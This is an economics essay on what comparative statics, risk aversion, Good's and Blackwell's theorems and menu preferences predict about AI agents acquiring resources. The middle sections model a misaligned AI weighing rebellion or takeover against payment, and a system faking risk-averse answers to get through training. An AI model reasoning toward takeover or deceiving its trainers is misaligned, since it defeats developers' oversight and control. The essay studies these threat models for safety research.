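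Like the law of demand, this result gives the direction of the change but not its size. It also depends on how scale enters the problem. Suppose an agent has to process *s* documents and can either buy one unit of computing power per document, at £1 each, or pay an outside service a flat £50. It buys 30 units for 30 documents and none for 80, because the outside service is cheaper for the larger task. Multiplying a fixed *B* cannot represent this switch.

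### Single crossing

Increasing differences compare the sizes of two gains, but a choice depends only on which option the agent ranks higher. Milgrom and Shannon's *Monotone Comparative Statics* (1994) identifies the condition on rankings that the conclusion requires. An objective has the *single-crossing property* if an agent that strictly prefers a higher choice to a lower one under θᴸ also strictly prefers it under θᴴ, and the same holds when the agent likes the higher choice at least as much. Increasing differences imply single crossing, but the reverse does not hold.

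The computing example shows that single crossing can hold even when increasing differences fails. Suppose that beyond some point extra machines interfere with each other, so that *B* falls. Raising the scale then makes the extra machines more harmful, which violates increasing differences. But if the agent likes the larger purchase at least as much at the old scale, the extra benefit must cover a positive extra cost, so *B*(*x*ᴴ) exceeds *B*(*x*ᴸ), and a larger scale strengthens the preference. So as long as computing power costs something, purchases never fall as scale rises, for any *B*.

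With one choice variable, single crossing is sufficient for the choice to rise with the condition, and Milgrom and Shannon proved it is also necessary if the prediction has to hold for every set of options. Suppose the property fails for some pair of choices, and those are the agent's only options. One possibility is that the agent likes *x*ᴴ at least as much as *x*ᴸ under θᴸ but prefers *x*ᴸ under θᴴ, so it may choose *x*ᴴ before the change and must choose *x*ᴸ after it. The other is that it prefers *x*ᴴ under θᴸ but is indifferent under θᴴ, so it must choose *x*ᴴ before the change and may choose *x*ᴸ after it. In both cases the choice can fall, and not because of a tie under both conditions. A forecaster who doesn't know what options an AI agent will have therefore needs single crossing, while one who knows the options can sometimes use a weaker condition.

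Predicting the behavior of an agent that makes several choices at once requires a further assumption. A bigger task may make both computing power and data more useful, but if data reduces the need for computing power, the agent may buy more data and less computing power. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on “Monotone Comparative Statics”*, separate the direct effect of a change on each choice from the indirect effect of the choices on one another. Milgrom and Shannon's theorem requires both effects to be upward, so the choices must complement one another as well as the condition that changes.

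Amir and Rietzke relax this requirement for comparisons between two regimes. Suppose one regime taxes an activity and the other subsidises it, and both the tax and the subsidy grow with each of the agent's choices. The choices then need to be complements only in some intermediate problem, such as the one with no tax or subsidy. The same reasoning would cover an AI agent that faces a penalty in one deployment and a bonus in another, but someone still has to show that its choices are complements when it faces neither.

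### Horizon and patience

An agent with a longer future may have more reason to gather resources. Suppose computing power lasts for *T* periods, and *x* units bring a benefit *b*(*x*) in each period. The agent then maximises *Tb*(*x*) − *cx*. This is the scale example with *T* in place of *s*, so a longer horizon never reduces the agent's purchases.

Now suppose instead that the agent has one job worth £100, which takes 12 machine-days, and that each machine costs £5 however long the agent keeps it. The agent buys six machines if it has two days to finish, but only two if it has six days. Going from two machines to six is worth £100 with the two-day deadline and nothing with the six-day one, so resources and time are substitutes, and a longer horizon leads this agent to acquire fewer resources.

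A longer horizon therefore raises spending on resources for all prices and sets of options only if time and resources are complements, at least in the ordinal sense of single crossing. If we know nothing about the agent's preferences, we have no reason to expect complementarity. Suppose an agent chooses between a little computing power and a lot, under a short horizon and under a long one, and assigns a different utility to each of the four combinations. There are 24 possible rankings of these combinations. When the horizon lengthens, the agent buys more in six of them, less in six, and the same amount in twelve. If all 24 rankings are equally likely, an increase is no more probable than a decrease.

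Complementarity depends on the agent or its environment, so a forecaster has to find out whether it holds. In the computing example, it holds for changes in price as long as the agent minds paying, because the supplier's bill grows with *x* whatever the agent wants. For changes in horizon, a forecaster would need to know whether the agent's resources last, whether its goal can be finished and whether waiting is a substitute for spending.

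Quah and Strulovici (2013), in *Discounting, Values, and Decisions*, study agents that receive a stream of gains and losses and decide only when to stop. They prove that the more patient of two such agents stops later, as long as stopping never brings a negative payment. The result holds even when the gains are random and the agent learns as it goes. A more patient agent therefore searches longer before accepting an offer, and experiments longer with an option whose value it doesn't know.

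Single crossing fails in these problems. Suppose a project earns £10 this year and loses £10.50 next year, and an agent that starts it must stay for both years. An agent that values next year's pound at 90p accepts, for a net gain of £0.55, while a more patient agent that values it at 99p refuses, because it counts the loss as about £10.40. The less patient agent therefore stays longer. If both can leave after the first year, however, both take the £10 and leave. Quah and Strulovici's theorem covers agents that can stop at any time, so it doesn't matter how they compare two dates that neither would choose.

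The condition on payments at the end matters too. Suppose closing a project costs £100 and keeping it open costs £3 a year, payable in advance. The less patient agent values a £100 bill due in a year at £95, so waiting costs it £98 in total and it waits. The more patient agent values the same bill at £99, which brings the total to £102, so it closes the project at once.

Quah and Strulovici also study agents that can build up a stock, such as wealth or capital. If an agent's utility always rises with the stock, then in a large class of models a more patient agent puts more effort into increasing it and has a larger stock at every date. This is close to a theorem that patient agents gather resources. But it assumes that more of the resource is always better for the agent, which is a large part of what the argument for instrumental convergence is meant to show.

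### The Le Chatelier principle

An agent can often adjust only some of its choices right away. According to the *Le Chatelier principle*, a name economists took from chemistry, the agent's response to a change grows as more of its choices become adjustable.

Suppose the price of computing power falls, and an AI agent can buy more of it immediately but can't change its data storage for a month. It buys more computing power at once. If the two are complements, the change eventually leads it to buy more storage as well, and the extra storage makes still more computing power worthwhile. Write *x*(*y*, θ) for the best amount of computing power when storage is *y* and the condition is θ, with a higher θ meaning cheaper computing power. If storage rises from *y*ᴸ to *y*ᴴ in the long run, then

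*x*(*y*ᴴ, θᴴ) ≥ *x*(*y*ᴸ, θᴴ) ≥ *x*(*y*ᴸ, θᴸ).

Each inequality is an application of Topkis's theorem, with the price as the changing condition on the right and storage on the left.

The argument also works if the second input is a substitute, such as human contractors. Cheaper computing power leads the agent to use fewer contractors, and having fewer contractors makes computing power more valuable.

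Paul Samuelson's 1947 version of the LeChatelier principle compared the slopes of short-run and long-run compensated demand at a long-run equilibrium, so it applied only to small price changes. In *The LeChatelier Principle* (1996), Milgrom and Roberts extended it to large changes, uncompensated demand and many problems outside demand theory.

The principle can fail if two inputs are substitutes at some levels of use and complements at others. In an example from Wolitzky, a firm can make $10 of output with either two units of labour or one unit each of labour and capital. Labour costs $2 a unit and capital costs $3, so the firm uses two units of labour. When the price of labour rises to $6, two units cost more than the output is worth. The firm can't obtain capital in the short run, so it shuts down, and its use of labour falls from two units to zero. In the long run it obtains a unit of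 capital and uses it with one unit of labour, for a total cost of $9, so its use of labour ends up only one unit below the original level, half the short-run drop.

Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2022), in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, show that under the usual complementarity conditions, some optimal short-run response lies between the old choice and the long-run one if moving any choice closer to its old level never raises the cost of adjustment. The principle therefore does not require some choices to be frozen while others are free. Without this condition on adjustment costs, an agent can overshoot. Suppose the best amount of computing power rises from 0 to 2 units, but the supplier leases no fewer than 3. An agent that loses the square of its distance from the ideal will take 3 and lose 1, rather than stay at 0 and lose 4.

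A more capable agent reacts more strongly to the same change if greater capability means only that it can adjust more of its choices, or adjust them more easily, and its objective and starting point are the same. But capability usually changes the starting point too. Suppose a task is worth $10 and the price of computing power rises from $2 to $6 a unit. An agent that needs two units for the task stops buying, because they would now cost $12. A more capable agent that needs only one unit keeps buying it. The weaker agent has reacted more strongly, which is consistent with the Le Chatelier principle because the principle compares one agent at two dates, not two agents with different abilities.

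The principle implies that a developer who changes an agent's costs in a short trial, while most of its other choices are fixed, will tend to underestimate how much the agent's behaviour would change over a long deployment. The example of Wolitzky's firm shows that even this prediction requires some knowledge of how the agent's options interact.

### Agents with a wrong model of the world

The results so far assume that the agent understands the consequences of its choices, or at least has correct beliefs about the risks. Ghosh (2025), in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*, examines which of them still hold when it doesn't. His agent considers a range of models of the world, none of them correct, and updates its beliefs based on what it observes. In the long run it settles on the model that best fits the data, but the data depend on its actions, which depend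 on the model.

One of his examples, adapted from work by Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo, concerns an agent that repeatedly chooses between high and low effort on a task. High effort guarantees success. The agent believes that the chance of success with low effort depends only on its ability, but it actually depends on whether the last attempt succeeded. Suppose low effort succeeds 80 per cent of the time after a success and 20 per cent after a failure, and success is worth 1. By the formulas for this example, if high effort costs 0.4, the agent comes to believe that low effort succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and it succeeds in two-thirds of periods overall. If the cost falls to 0.3, its estimate rises to 70 per cent and its overall success rate to five-sixths. It also chooses high effort more often, in about 44 per cent of periods instead of 17 per cent, so the usual prediction holds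 even though the agent never learns how the task works.

Ghosh's general result covers any change that would raise an agent's actions if its beliefs stayed the same. Under his assumptions, such a change raises the agent's long-run estimate of whatever it is learning about. By his theorem, its long-run actions then rise if a higher estimate encourages higher actions, and fall if it discourages them. To predict the direction for an agent that keeps learning, a forecaster therefore has to know how its beliefs affect its actions, because the direct effect of a change can give the wrong sign.

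Ghosh gets these results by assuming complementarity in more places than Topkis does. The agent's payoff and its models must both make higher actions more worthwhile in better circumstances, and better outcomes must lead it to favour higher estimates. In another of his examples, a saver that meets these conditions underestimates the return on saving and saves too little, but still saves more when it is more patient.

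Some mistaken beliefs lead an agent to accumulate less. Dekel and colleagues consider a wishful thinker that chooses how optimistic to be about its future income, with a penalty for departing from a realistic belief. It saves no more than a realist with the same preferences, because a higher expected income makes saving less valuable. In Ghosh's version of a model of overconfidence, an agent that overrates its own ability blames disappointing results on its circumstances, and the more overconfident it is, the less effort it eventually makes. Two AI systems with the same goal and patience could therefore acquire quite different amounts of resources if training has left them with different mistaken beliefs.

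## Choices under risk when only the shape of utility is known

Even an agent with accurate beliefs often has to choose between gambles. An outsider who doesn't know the agent's utility function may still know something about its shape, for example that more money is always better, or that each extra dollar matters less than the last. That is enough to predict some choices. These predictions assume that the agent maximises expected utility, which is a stronger assumption than that it ranks outcomes consistently.

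### Stochastic dominance

Suppose lottery A pays $0, $50 or $100 with chances of 20, 30 and 50 per cent, and lottery B pays the same prizes with chances of 30, 30 and 40 per cent. A is more likely to pay at least $50 (80 per cent against 70) and more likely to pay $100. One lottery has *first-order stochastic dominance* over another if, for every amount, it is at least as likely to pay that much or more, and for at least one amount it is more likely to do so.

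Every agent that prefers more money to less chooses A. The expected utility of either lottery is

*u*(0) + Pr(at least 50)·[*u*(50) − *u*(0)] + Pr(100)·[*u*(100) − *u*(50)].

Both probabilities are 0.1 higher for A, so A is ahead by 0.1·[*u*(100) − *u*(0)], which is positive for any increasing *u*.

A *risk-averse* agent would rather have a gamble's average payment for certain than take the gamble. Its utility function is concave, which means that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Let lottery C pay $40 or $60 with equal chances, and lottery D pay $20 or $80. Both average $50, and neither has first-order dominance. C's lead in expected utility is half of

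[*u*(40) − *u*(20)] − [*u*(80) − *u*(60)].

Each bracket is the value of an extra $20, and the agent is poorer in the first. A risk-averse agent values an extra $20 at least as much when it is poorer, so it never prefers D. C has *second-order stochastic dominance* over D, which means that C's average shortfall is no larger than D's for every target amount and smaller for some. With a target of $50, the average shortfall is $5 for C and $15 for D.

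If D's top prize rises to $90, D's average exceeds C's and C no longer dominates D. An agent with linear utility now chooses D, while one whose utility is the square root of its money still chooses C.

### A sure $40 against a chance of $100

Suppose an agent with no other money can choose between $40 for certain and a chance *p* of $100. If *p* is 0.40 or less, the gamble pays no more than $40 on average, so the sure payment second-order stochastically dominates it and every risk-averse agent takes the $40.

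When *p* is above 0.40, whether an agent gambles depends on how sharply its utility function bends. An agent with linear utility gambles when 100*p* > 40, or *p* > 0.40. An agent with square-root utility gambles only when 10*p* > √40 ≈ 6.32, or *p* above about 0.63. Concavity alone sets no upper limit below 1 on this threshold, because an agent with no use for money beyond $40 is also risk-averse and refuses the gamble at every *p* below 1.

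### The Arrow–Pratt measure

Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt measured the bend in a utility function by

*A*(*w*) = −*u*″(*w*) / *u*′(*w*),

where *w* is the agent's wealth. Multiplying a utility function by 10 changes none of the agent's choices, and dividing by *u*′ makes sure that it doesn't change the measure either. Linear utility has *A* = 0. Square-root utility has *A* = 1/(2*w*), so the agent becomes less risk-averse as it gets richer. The function *u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−α*w*) has *A* = α at every level of wealth, a property called *constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA).

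If one agent's measure is at least as high as another's at every level of wealth, and they start equally rich, it accepts no gamble in place of a sure sum that the other would refuse. It also puts no more money into a risky asset. Suppose the asset gains or loses *r* per dollar compared with a safe one, and the less risk-averse agent, with utility *u*, does best by investing *a* dollars. At that point a little more investment brings no expected benefit:

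E[*r*·*u*′(*w* + *ar*)] = 0.

Pratt showed that the more risk-averse agent's utility is an increasing concave function φ of *u*. This agent's version of the sum multiplies each term by the slope of φ, which is lower when the asset does well than when it does badly. Gains therefore count for less relative to losses, so the sum is zero or negative and the agent invests *a* or less.

For example, suppose each dollar invested has a 60 per cent chance of gaining a dollar and is otherwise lost. A CARA agent invests about $20 if α is 0.01 and about $10 if α is 0.02. Both invest something because every risk-averse agent with a smooth utility function buys at least a little of an asset whose expected return is higher than the safe one's.

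### Wealth and other risks

The CARA agent with α = 0.01 invests the same $20 whether it owns $100 or $1 million, while the square-root agent invests about 38 per cent of whatever it has. The other risks an agent holds also affect its choices. The table shows how likely the $100 must be before each agent prefers the gamble to the sure $40, depending on what else it owns.

| Utility | Nothing else | $500 for certain | Even chance of $0 or $1,000 |
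|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Square root | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The second and third columns have the same average wealth, but the square-root agent is far more cautious when that wealth is uncertain. An independent risk multiplies the CARA agent's expected *e*^(−α*w*) by the same factor whichever option it picks, so the risk doesn't affect its choice. If an AI system is a CARA agent, its choices can therefore be predicted from α alone, without knowing what it owns or expects to receive, but this isn't true if it has square-root utility.

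Noise can reverse these comparisons. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) finds that all twelve models it tests are risk-averse in a portfolio task, and shows that a language model samples its next word by the same rule as a standard economic model of noisy choice. Under that rule, when the gap in utility between two options is small, the agent chooses each almost equally often. Consider $1,000 for certain against an even chance of $900 or $1,050. The utility gap in favour of the certain $1,000 is about 0.01 for a CARA agent with α = 0.001, but only 0.00003 for one with α = 0.01. With equal noise, the more risk-averse agent therefore picks the gamble more often. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) finds that for CARA agents such reversals occur under every noise specification in a broad class.

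### The proposal to make AI systems risk-averse

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) applies this theory to AI systems that turn out to have the wrong goals. Suppose such a system could rebel against its developers, gaining enormous resources *W* with probability *q* and nothing otherwise. The developers offer it *x* dollars to cooperate, and it thinks the probability that they will pay is *r*. If its utility is linear in resources, it cooperates only when *rx* > *qW*. If it had an even chance of taking over the universe, it would have to be offered at least half the universe to cooperate.

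Forethought, a research organisation, suggests training AI systems towards CARA instead. Utility then never exceeds 1, so rebellion is worth at most *q*, however large *W* is. Cooperation is worth *r*(1 − *e*^(−α*x*)), and it wins whenever *r* > *q* and

*x* > (1/α)·ln[*r*/(*r* − *q*)].

If α = 0.01, rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and the system has a 51 per cent chance of being paid, $394 is enough to deter rebellion. For a system that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, that is equivalent to a permanent wage of about 10 cents a day.

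Payment can secure cooperation across a wide range of α. At 0.000001, the system is almost risk-neutral about sums around $1,000, but about $3.94 million is still enough. If α is above about 0.07, however, the system would choose a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 over a 51 per cent chance of receiving $394 for cooperating.

The proposal assumes that an AI system broadly prefers likely modest payments to less likely enormous ones, that it can spend the money on what it cares about, and that it thinks the offer is more likely to be honored than a rebellion is to succeed. The system's preferences don't have to match the formula exactly.

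### What concavity alone guarantees

From concavity alone, we can infer that a risk-averse system will accept a certain payment equal to the average gain from rebellion, which is still half the universe in the example. An agent with square-root utility would still want a quarter of the universe if payment were certain, and about 96 per cent of it if the chance of payment were 51 per cent.

The price is low because CARA utility has a ceiling and the agent gets close to it quickly as its resources grow. Forethought points out that if utility has no ceiling, some prize is always large enough to make rebellion worthwhile. The developers therefore need to instil a kind of risk aversion under which a sum they can afford already gives the system nearly all the utility it could ever get from resources.

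### The unknown good behind the resources

An AI system may want resources only for what they can buy. Let *g*(*w*) be the amount of its preferred good that it can obtain with *w* dollars, and *v* its utility from that good. Its utility from money is then *v*(*g*(*w*)), whose shape depends on both *g* and *v*. Suppose the system wants paperclips and can make them only with a machine that costs $100. It has no use for $40, so it would give up a sure $40 for any chance of $100, however small the chance and however risk-averse it is about paperclips. A system with linear utility in paperclips would be risk-averse in dollars if each paperclip cost more to make than the last.

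Choices between sums of money cannot separate an agent's attitude to risk from how much use it has for more money. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* that someone who takes a small sure sum may dislike risk or may have no use for a large one. They also find that most newer language models choose almost risk-neutrally.

Either explanation works for the proposal, because only the combined function matters. Forethought argues that training on real resources should shape that function. If a system values paperclips linearly and can turn each dollar into one more paperclip, it will be risk-neutral in dollars, provided it knows this and acts on it. Training it to be risk-averse in dollars must therefore change its values, its beliefs or its rationality. Changing its beliefs or rationality would hurt its performance elsewhere in training, so Forethought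 conjectures that its values would change. The system is paid in real resources rather than points because it could be risk-averse in points and still value paperclips linearly.

The argument covers only the sums that come up in training. Suppose a system has CARA utility from money, plus 100 units of utility if it controls the world. It would make the same choices as a CARA agent in every gamble over a few thousand dollars, so no test with small sums could distinguish the two. But a 50 per cent chance of control is worth 50 units to it, and no payment is worth more than 1. A new technology that only a world government could afford might create such a jump in utility without any change in what the system ultimately values.

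### Objections and replies

A system that is nearly certain of winning will rebel no matter what it is offered, because *q* is then higher than any believable *r*. Forethought accepts this, and Tarsney likewise finds instrumental convergence most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Forethought hopes that less powerful systems will come first, and that developers can pay them to reveal their goals and help align their successors.

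A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that this would remove the warning people might get from an early, failed rebellion. The reply was that paying a system to show that it is misaligned would have a similar effect without the damage. That seems too optimistic to me as a general claim about public opinion, since people can dismiss a paid confession more easily than an attack. But a confession avoids the risk that an attack succeeds.

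CARA utility has no lower bound, so very bad outcomes can weigh heavily in an agent's choices. In one of Forethought's examples, a system with α = 0.01 wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. It would give up any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Such a system might try to take over the world to prevent catastrophes. Suppose there is a 20 per cent risk of 2,000 red paperclips, which only a successful takeover would remove. Rebelling halves the risk to 10 per cent. Cooperating leaves it at 20 per cent, but in 51 per cent of those cases the system also has $394 to spend on blue paperclips, which reduces the harm, measured in utility, by about 98 per cent. Cooperating is therefore equivalent to a 9.998 per cent risk of the full catastrophe, so the system narrowly prefers it to rebelling.

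That calculation assumes that the system can still collect and spend its pay during the catastrophe. Forethought concedes that the problem is not fully solved. If an instruction multiplied a tiny risk of catastrophe by 1,000, the system would obey only if it were more than 99.9 per cent sure that it could still collect and spend its pay. Forethought therefore advises against combining CARA with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

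Outsiders might also try to bribe a system that works for so little. But a CARA agent that believes it has a 51 per cent chance of getting $394 from its developers will turn down a 50 per cent chance of any amount, however large, from anyone else. The developers keep this advantage only as long as the system trusts them more than it trusts outsiders.

Preferring a chance of $394 to a nearly equal chance of the universe looks absurd, and a reflective system might abandon that preference. Forethought replies that CARA agents meet all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so the usual schemes for extracting sure losses don't work on them. Many risk-averse agents would accept a long series of independent gambles that they would refuse one at a time, but a CARA agent that refuses each gamble also refuses the series.

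### Training at low stakes

Developers can safely offer only small gambles in training, but the choice that matters has enormous stakes. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to make risk-averse choices at low stakes, then tested it on hypothetical gambles up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The model picked the safe option about 2 per cent of the time before training and about 70 per cent of the time after training with the best methods. Zhang and colleagues consider this too inconsistent for a reliable failsafe.

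In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to be risk-averse by using a description of a character instead of sample gambles. They gave one copy of a model a written description that included the line "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control", and trained a second copy to respond as the first did. When they changed the format of the test, for instance by asking for an action rather than an answer, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models chose correctly 90 and 95 per cent of the time. Models trained on sample gambles did so 46 to 57 per cent of the time. On two Gemma models the older methods did as well or better, and one character-trained Gemma model was too cautious on every gamble close to the point of indifference. All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards to later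 ones.

These tests measure what models choose when nothing is at stake. A system that already wants to take over could give risk-averse answers to get through training, and Forethought acknowledges that the method would then fail. It hopes developers can instil risk aversion before a system can deceive them this way, and cites an experiment in which a single pass over 32 examples made GPT-4o's choices risk-averse.

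## Free information and larger sets of options

Predictions about gambles require some knowledge of an agent's utility function, but two results hold for every utility function. An agent that simply picks its best option is never worse off with more options, and an expected utility maximiser never expects to do worse by looking at free information before it acts.

The first takes one line to prove. A *menu* is the set of options open to an agent at a later choice. Suppose an agent will pick the best option from menu *A*, and someone adds the options in *B*. The old best option is still available, so

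max *u* over *A* ∪ *B* ≥ max *u* over *A*.

If the new options are bad, the agent ignores them. The proof needs only a ranking that stays the same until the agent chooses.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved the result about information in a short note in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the problem to philosophers who asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on more evidence, when a probability based on less can be just as correct relative to the evidence it uses. Good's answer was that a bettor with more evidence can expect to do at least as well as she would with less. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

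Suppose an observation has several possible results, and result *k* has probability *P*(*k*). Let EU(*a* | *k*) be the expected utility of action *a* given that result. An agent that acts without looking has to pick one action for all the results, so it gets

max over *a* of Σ *P*(*k*)·EU(*a* | *k*).

If it looks first, it can pick the best action for each result:

Σ *P*(*k*)·[max over *a* of EU(*a* | *k*)].

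Let *a*\* be the action the agent would take without looking. After any result, the best action is at least as good as *a*\*, so each term of the second sum is at least as large as the matching term for *a*\*. So looking first never lowers expected utility, and it raises expected utility unless one action is best after every result that might occur.

For example, suppose one of two servers is faulty, each equally likely, and an agent earns 1 for naming the right one. A log points to the faulty server 80 per cent of the time. The agent expects to earn 0.5 without the log and 0.8 with it, so the log is worth 0.3.

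The log adds to the agent's set of plans without removing any. Without the log, the agent can name the first server or the second, and each plan is worth 0.5. With it, the agent can also name the server the log points to, which is worth 0.8, or the other one, which is worth 0.2.

If the agent could also restart both servers and earn 1 whichever one was faulty, that action would be best in both states and the log would be worth 0. The log is also worth 0 to an agent that starts out 90 per cent sure that the first server is faulty. Even if the log points to the second server, this agent is still about 69 per cent sure that the first is faulty, so it never changes its choice.

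### Blackwell's theorem

When is one source of information better than another for every agent, whatever it wants and whatever it has to decide? Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that this is so exactly when the second source is a *garbled* copy of the first. Garbling means reading the first source and adding noise, with odds that don't depend on the true state. If σ(*d* | *s*) is the probability that the first source reports *d* in state *s*, the garbled source reports *d*′ with probability

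σ′(*d*′ | *s*) = Σ κ(*d*, *d*′)·σ(*d* | *s*),

where κ(*d*, *d*′) is the chance that the noise turns *d* into *d*′.

The garbled copy can't be better than the original, because an agent with the original can add the noise itself and do whatever it would have done with the copy. If a program reverses the log's answer a quarter of the time, for instance, the garbled copy is right only 65 per cent of the time and is worth 0.15 instead of 0.3. The other half of the theorem, which is harder to prove, is that if one source is not a garbled copy of another, it does better than the other in at least one decision problem.

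For many pairs of sources, neither is better for every task. Suppose a diagnostic tool identifies the faulty server with certainty half the time and reports nothing otherwise. An agent that uses it names the right server 75 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the log, so the log is better for the original task. If naming the wrong server instead has a payoff of −9 and the agent may decline to answer, a guess based on the log has an expected payoff of −1. The agent would do better to decline, so the log is worthless, while the tool is worth 0.5. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* notes that garbling can only pull beliefs towards the prior, so adding noise to the log can't produce the tool's certainty.

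We can therefore predict that an expected utility maximiser will never pay more for a garbled copy than for the original, but if neither of two sources is a garbled copy of the other, which one it prefers depends on its goals. *Multi-agent decision making* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to groups of language models that answer a question by voting or debate. The group's answer depends only on what its members know, so it is a garbled copy of their pooled information. Suppose two models each favour answer A with 51 per cent confidence and a third favours B with 99 per cent. A majority vote picks A, but if the models' evidence is independent and the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the pooled evidence strongly favours B.

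### The strict desire for flexibility

An agent that already knows what it will choose gains nothing from a larger menu. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied agents that strictly want one. Such an agent likes every menu at least as much as any part of it, and it may like two menus combined more than either alone. Kreps showed that, given one further condition, it chooses menus as if it were uncertain about its future tastes:

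*U*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*t*)·[max over *x* in *A* of *u*ₜ(*x*)],

where *t* is a possible future taste. The further condition is that options which add nothing to a menu also add nothing to a larger menu containing it.

Suppose a diner is equally likely to want salad or steak tonight, and gets a payoff of 10 from the dish she wants and 4 from the other. A restaurant that serves only one dish is worth 7 to her on average, and one that serves both is worth 10. An AI agent that doesn't know which task it will get next has the same reason to keep tools it isn't using.

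Flexibility and information often make each other more valuable. In the server example, the log and the option to name the second server are each worth nothing alone, but together they add 0.3. An extra option can also replace information, as the option to restart both servers replaces the log.

### How close this comes to universal instrumental convergence

The theorems about menus and information are the closest thing economics has to a universal form of instrumental convergence. Unlike Bostrom's thesis, they cover every goal within their assumptions, so using them doesn't require counting goals or arguing about how training selects them. They also bear on several of the instrumental goals he lists. An agent that understands the world better has better information, and an agent with more money has a larger menu, as long as it can leave the extra money unspent.

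However, "never worse" is weaker than "better". An agent that is indifferent to free information may ignore it, and Good's theorem doesn't imply that the agent will make an effort to get any.

The larger menu must also contain everything on the smaller one. Having more money meets this condition, but survival often doesn't. If developers would replace a switched-off agent with a more capable successor, the agent can't get that outcome by staying on, unless it can later switch itself off with the same result. An agent that wants what the successor would achieve may therefore prefer to be switched off. When neither menu contains the other, comparing them requires a way of counting or sampling goals, which is why Turner and colleagues count options in Markov models and Tarsney treats power as a larger set of lotteries.

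Finally, the agent must not care about the act of looking itself. Shah's twitching creature won't read a free report if reading it means missing a twitch.

### Costs

The server log is worth 0.3, so an agent that must give up 0.4 to get it declines. Using information or examining options also takes time and computing power, so an agent that must examine every option on a long menu may do better with a short one.

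Information that seems free can still have drawbacks. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, by the philosopher Schwarz, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She can first find out for free who the villain is, but this would spoil the novel and leave her with the biography, which she likes less. Wheeler reports the standard reply that such cases are not exceptions to the theorem, because the information isn't really free. This reply weakens the prediction, though, because an outsider who doesn't know what an agent values can't tell which information is free for it.

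### Other players who react

Information can hurt an agent if others know the agent has it. Suppose a used car is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound car is worth £800 to its owner and £1,000 to a buyer, and a faulty one is worth nothing to the owner and £200 to the buyer. If neither knows which it is, they can trade at £500, and each expects to gain £100.

Now suppose the owner has the car inspected, and the buyer knows about the inspection but not its result. The owner will sell for less than £800 only if the car is faulty. The buyer won't pay £800 or more, because the car is worth £600 to him on average. The car is therefore sold only if it is faulty, for perhaps £100, so the owner's expected gain falls from £100 to £50. A secret inspection would have raised the expected gain to £250, since the owner could have sold a faulty car for £500 and kept a sound one. Good's theorem holds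 for the secret inspection because the buyer's offer stays the same.

Others can also react in advance. In another of Schwarz's cases, an agent chooses between a black box and a white box, and may look out of the window first. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she predicted that the agent would look, and $2 in the white box if she predicted that it wouldn't. The agent thinks each prediction equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box, with an expected payoff of $1. If it looks, it becomes confident that she predicted this and takes the black box, which had an expected payoff of only $0.50 by its original estimate. The calculation assumes causal decision theory, which holds the contents of the boxes fixed whether or not the agent looks. Developers who test copies of an AI system before giving it access to something are in a similar position to the predictor.

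Better information can even harm people who have no conflict of interest. In *Value of Information in Social Learning*, Sato and Shimizu (2026) study people who decide one after another, each seeing a private signal and the earlier decisions. They show that giving everyone a better signal, in Blackwell's sense, can leave some of them worse off, because it can make early decisions less revealing to those who decide later. If people could see one another's signals instead of only their decisions, better signals would always help.

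### Commitment

Having more options can also leave someone worse off, for the same reason. Suppose a user lets an AI agent spend up to £1,000 on a laptop that costs the seller £500, and the seller makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the seller knows the limit, she asks for just under £1,000. If the user had instead set a limit of £600 that the seller could verify, she would have asked for just under £600, so the higher limit costs the user about £400.

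The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining on such cases. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he quotes his earlier conclusion that "weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate". An AI agent that understands this may give up options, contrary to what a simple reading of instrumental convergence predicts. But it would still value having the option to bind itself.

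### Temptation

A person may also want fewer options because of how she expects to behave. In an example from Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, someone who wants a vegetarian lunch knows in the morning that she will crave a hamburger by noon. She may choose a vegetarian restaurant to keep the hamburger off the menu. They represent her preferences over menus by

*U*(*A*) = max over *x* in *A* of [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max over *y* in *A* of *v*(*y*),

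where *u* is how she ranks meals when she can commit in advance, and *v* is how tempting they are.

Suppose the vegetarian meal has *u* = 10 and *v* = 0, and the hamburger has *u* = 4 and *v* = 3. A menu with only the vegetarian meal is worth 10 to her, and a menu with only the hamburger is worth 4. If the menu has both, she orders the vegetarian meal, but having to resist the hamburger lowers the menu's value by 3, to 7. If the hamburger's *v* were 8, she would order it, and the menu with both would be worth only 4.

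In this model, combining two menus never produces one that is better than the better menu or worse than the worse menu. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) argues that this rules out some plausible kinds of temptation. For instance, if temptations add up, the combined menu could be worse than either menu alone.

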